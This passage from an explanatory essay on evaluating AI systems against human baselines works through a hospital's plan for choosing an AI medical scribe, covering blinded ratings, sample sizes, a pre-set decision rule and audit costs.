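Correctness scores need a human baseline too. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, report that the best model scored only 12% on their benchmark of work in fields such as chip design and law. That score alone doesn't show whether a professional would do better. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, compares people and a model in accounting. Twelve junior accountants averaged about 37% on four tasks, while Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts. Barton works for Mercor, which publishes the benchmark behind the tasks, but the gap is very large. Even so, 20 perfect attempts don't rule out occasional errors, since a model that failed 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 20 right.

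One way to weight errors by harm is to let a single serious error outweigh everything else. In a legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs, work that contains a material fabrication gets no credit, even if it meets every requirement. A less drastic method is to assign a penalty to each kind of error and add them up. If the penalty is 1 for a trivial error and 100 for a serious one, a scribe that makes 200 trivial errors does better than one that makes 100 trivial errors and two serious ones. Evaluators should set the penalties before they see the results, because different penalties could change the winner.

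When evaluators know which facts should vary, they can easily check variety by counting those facts. For open-ended writing, they need embeddings or a method such as HUSE.

### A plan for choosing an AI scribe

Suppose a hospital whose clinicians write 100,000 notes a year is considering three AI scribes. It wants to know which is best and whether that one is good enough to buy.

The hospital first records 60 visits, with the patients' consent, while clinicians write their notes as usual. Each scribe then drafts a note from every recording, which gives four notes per visit. The clinicians' notes are the human baseline, like the already merged patches in METR's study. The hospital deliberately includes difficult visits, such as those with an interpreter or a noisy room, or those like the knee patient's, where an allergy is mentioned only in passing.

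Two clinicians who weren't at the visit listen to each recording and score the four notes on a ten-item version of the PDQI-9. The hospital has put all the notes into the same layout and doesn't say who wrote them. If the difference between a scribe's score and the clinician's has a standard deviation of 6 points out of 50 across visits, the average difference will have a 95% margin of error of about 1.5 points.

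The raters then guess who wrote each note. Suppose they call 66% of the best scribe's drafts AI, and 30% of the clinicians' notes, so H − F is 0.36. If believing that AI wrote a note lowers its score by 2 points, that belief accounts for about 0.7 points of any gap. A deficit of 4 points would be mostly real, but a deficit of 1 point might be mostly a label effect. The hospital doesn't use the guesses to rank the scribes, because the easiest one to recognise may be the one that correctly writes "allergies not established".

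Somebody also counts how many patients who mentioned an allergy have it in their notes, to catch a scribe that regularly leaves allergies out.

Sixty visits are too few to measure rare errors, and the note a clinician signs ultimately matters, not the draft. So the hospital tries the best scribe on new visits, randomly choosing for each one whether the clinician writes the note or edits the scribe's draft. Every clinician does both, so a careless one affects both groups of notes equally.

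An auditor listens to each recording, lists the allergies, medicines, doses, diagnoses and plans, and checks the signed note against the list. On the same day, the auditor also asks the clinician about examination findings, which the recording may not include. A second auditor reviews every suspected error that could seriously harm the patient if nobody corrected it.

The hospital expects serious errors in 2% of the clinicians' own notes and will accept a rate at most two points higher with the scribe. If the two rates are really equal, the number of notes needed in each group for an 80% chance of showing that the scribe is within the margin is about:

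n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.02² ≈ 606

The 1.645 sets a 5% limit on the chance of approving a scribe that is really two percentage points worse, and the 0.842 corresponds to 80% power. The term 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 is the variance of the difference between one note from each group, and the 0.02 in the denominator is the margin. The auditors check about 1,212 notes.

A margin of two percentage points may be too wide, since it would allow up to 2,000 extra notes with serious errors per 100,000. A one-point margin would halve that number but require about 2,400 notes in each group. The hospital has to decide whether the stricter limit justifies the larger sample.

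Before the audit begins, the hospital writes down its decision rule. It will buy the scribe only if both of these hold:

1. The upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval for the increase in serious errors is below two points. If the clinicians' own notes contain 12 serious errors in 606, for example, the scribe group may have at most 15.
2. Clinicians spend at least two minutes less on each note, including the time to check and correct the draft.

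Without a written rule, someone could decide that 18 errors against 12 is close enough because the doctors like the product.

The audit can't show whether clinicians will keep checking drafts carefully once they are used to the scribe. To find out, the hospital plants errors in drafts from visits with actors playing patients, so that nothing false enters a real patient's record, and repeats the exercise six months later. With 100 planted errors each time, the hospital would probably detect a fall in the catch rate from 70% to 50%. It also repeats part of the audit whenever the vendor changes the scribe's model.

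### Costs and a cheaper version

If auditing a note takes 25 minutes, auditing 1,212 notes takes about 505 hours. Second opinions might add 45 hours and the earlier ratings 70, for a total of 620 hours, or $62,000 at $100 an hour. A scribe that saves two minutes on each of 100,000 notes a year saves about 3,300 hours a year, so the hospital would recover the evaluation time in about ten weeks.

A clinic that writes 5,000 notes a year would need almost four years, so it needs a smaller test. It could audit 60 signed notes, which takes about 25 hours, and reject the scribe if three or more contain a serious error. This rule would reject a scribe with a 10% rate of serious errors about 95% of the time, and wrongly reject one with a 2% rate about 12% of the time. A scribe with a 5% rate would still pass about 42% of the time. The small audit protects the clinic from a very bad scribe but doesn't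 show that the scribe it buys is as good as its clinicians.

AI judges can reduce the cost of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues' automatic grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other (71%). *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used an AI judge instead of experts for GDPval tasks, and in a check, three AI judges agreed with one another on 72% to 77% of comparisons. But judges can agree because they share a blind spot, and the AI checkers that Fox and colleagues tested were weak at noticing omissions. The clinic could use an AI checker to flag doubtful statements and have a person with the recording look for missing facts.

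Small clinics could also pool their results. Twenty clinics that each audited 60 notes in the same way would have 1,200, nearly as many as the hospital. They would need contracts that let them compare named products, which the veterans study lacked.
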